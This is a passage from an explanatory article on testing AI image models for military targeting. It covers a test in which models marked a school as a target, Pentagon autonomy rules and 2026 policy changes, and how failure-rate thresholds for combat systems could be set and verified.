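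These percentages come from small numbers of trials. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* reports that Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, so its true rate on this task could be anywhere from about 50% to 83%. If the OpenAI models also had 32 trials each, a model that scored zero could have a true rate of up to 9%. When the researchers described the task differently, the OpenAI models marked the school in 28%, 34% and 41% of trials. The photographs were the same, so the test partly measured how each model responds to the wording of a request.

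The score also depends on how often a model refuses to mark targets, because a model that marks nothing can't mark a school. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, marked at least one target in only 6% of its responses to satellite pictures, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. A very low rate of marking schools might therefore reflect good recognition or frequent refusals, and a buyer who wanted a working targeting aid would need to know which.

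The sceptic's objection to ImageNet-A applies here in a weaker form. Vals chose Minab because a real targeting process had got it wrong, so the 69% doesn't measure how often the model would mistake schools in general. But nobody chose the site because Claude fails on it, so it is a fair example of a naturally occurring hard input, a civilian building with a military past and military neighbours. The result suggests that recent photographs would not by themselves have prevented the error. However, the models had less information than an analyst, because the school had a website and active social media that a person or program could have found by searching.

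An Anthropic spokesperson said that the uses in the report were clearly against the company's rules and that the tests assess image recognition, not Claude's part in any real operation, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. The company also holds that today's frontier models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets* points out that Vals tested commercial models, and the versions that companies supply to the military may behave differently. The results don't show that AI selected the school in February.

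### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quotes the directive's requirement for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for "realistic" testing, both during development and in operational conditions.

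The directive covers both shift and attack. Testers have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings and against opponents who adapt and take practical countermeasures. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must end it or get further input from the operator. Developers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate, so it doesn't settle when engineers have reduced these risks enough. Each programme must also decide which conditions a realistic test should include.

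It also wouldn't have covered Maven, which supports human decisions about targets, or the chatbot in the ship case, which wrote text. Neither is a weapon that selects and engages targets, though both can affect whom a weapon hits.

In January 2026 the Pentagon released an AI Acceleration Strategy that requires adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not in law. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the January memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The Daily Caller News Foundation, writing after OpenAI's call in September for national safety rules, still describes that requirement as Pentagon policy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the strategy may have weakened the directive that contains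 the requirement without repealing it.

Supporters of the strategy have a reasonable case, because some of the old procedures were slow for reasons unrelated to safety. War on the Rocks describes authorisations for government networks that take 12 to 18 months, during which a developer may replace the model several times. It calls the removal of such barriers "long overdue" and argues that competition between militaries depends more on how widely each one adopts AI than on who fields the most advanced system first. An army that waits may fight with worse tools, which can also lead to civilian deaths.

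The same article calls the removal of barriers "necessary, but insufficient", because the Pentagon has too few people and facilities to test what it adopts. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by about half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Pentagon relies on benchmarks that vendors provide. In the latest public figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the same evaluations. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether that gap has closed. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that lower safety thresholds may weaken the United States against China, because opponents will find and exploit the flaws.

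Thirty days may be enough time to test a classifier on the number of pictures required. About 35 people could, in a month, label the 3 million pictures needed for a one-in-a-million limit on the error rate, and they can do it before the developer releases the model. With a large collection of labelled pictures ready, testers could check each new image classifier in under a week. They would have to keep the collection secret, or vendors might tune their models to it. But testers can't collect pictures of the next war in a month, and perhaps can't in peacetime at all.

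### Whether combat can have a numerical target

An article in The Cipher Brief recommends that the Pentagon approve models for specific uses, based on statistical tests of their accuracy under the variables of the mission, instead of declaring them safe in general. This fits well with conditional targets, which limit the failure rate under a named condition, as the Walske criteria do for accidents. Suppose a drone's software must recognise the red cross or red crescent on an ambulance. The buyer could require it to miss no more than 1 marked ambulance in 1,000 in each of six conditions, such as smoke, darkness and snow. Showing this would take about 18,000 trials in total without a miss, which is affordable, and the buyer would not have to predict how common each condition will be in the next war.

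Opponents can reply that combat conditions can't be listed. Twenty conditions that are each present or absent have over a million combinations, and testing each combination 3,000 times would take more than 3 billion trials. Smoke from burning oil may differ from the smoke on the test range, and mud may cover half of the red cross. Nor can anyone randomly sample future battles the way an insurer can sample last month's claims. Some failures don't come from physical conditions, so a list of weather and lighting would miss them. Santoro mentions researchers' warning that, after combatants use one civilian vehicle unlawfully, a system might class all similar vehicles as targets.

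The enemy is a further problem for any list. If soldiers learn that the software spares vehicles with a red cross, some may paint one on an ammunition truck. The law of war forbids this, but it has happened in past wars. The software would still recognise real ambulances at the same rate, but the meaning of the symbol would change, as with the pleas and promises of the loan applicants. The commander may then order the operators to ignore the symbol.

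A different proposal is to compare the machine with people. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could reduce civilian deaths. He cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan, which attributed about half of those it examined to misidentification. The Belfer Center finds it plausible that AI will make misidentification rarer, and describes systems that look for civilians or protected symbols and can pause an engagement. By this comparison, requiring no more than one failure in a million could prevent the use of a system that would save lives.

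A comparison between a model and human analysts, like a score for the model alone, is only meaningful if the test conditions are named. A model might beat analysts on tanks in open desert and do much worse on buildings in a town, so its average would depend on the share of each in the test. The comparison would also have to measure analysts under wartime conditions, with 15 minutes or less per target, since that is the commander's alternative. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* considers it an open question whether current military systems meet any defined set of thresholds, because their evaluations are not public. Supporters who expect the systems to reduce civilian deaths and critics who expect more deaths both lack the figures that would settle the dispute.

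The case for narrow functions seems stronger when the condition is physical, the enemy gains little by changing it, and the system can detect it. Finding naval mines on a sandy seabed might meet these criteria, but deciding whether a building is a military objective does not, because the answer depends on who uses the building now and on records that may be years old.

Even so, somebody had foreseen one of the conditions at Minab, out-of-date intelligence, and had built prompts into the platform to deal with it. Those prompts could have had a conditional target, for example that no more than 1 in 10,000 strikes on a site with an old record should go ahead without someone looking at new pictures. Testers could verify the software's part of this with about 30,000 simulated records, if it handled every one correctly. They would also have to measure how often people override the prompt when they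 have 1,000 targets to approve in a day, and a peacetime exercise would probably greatly underestimate that rate.
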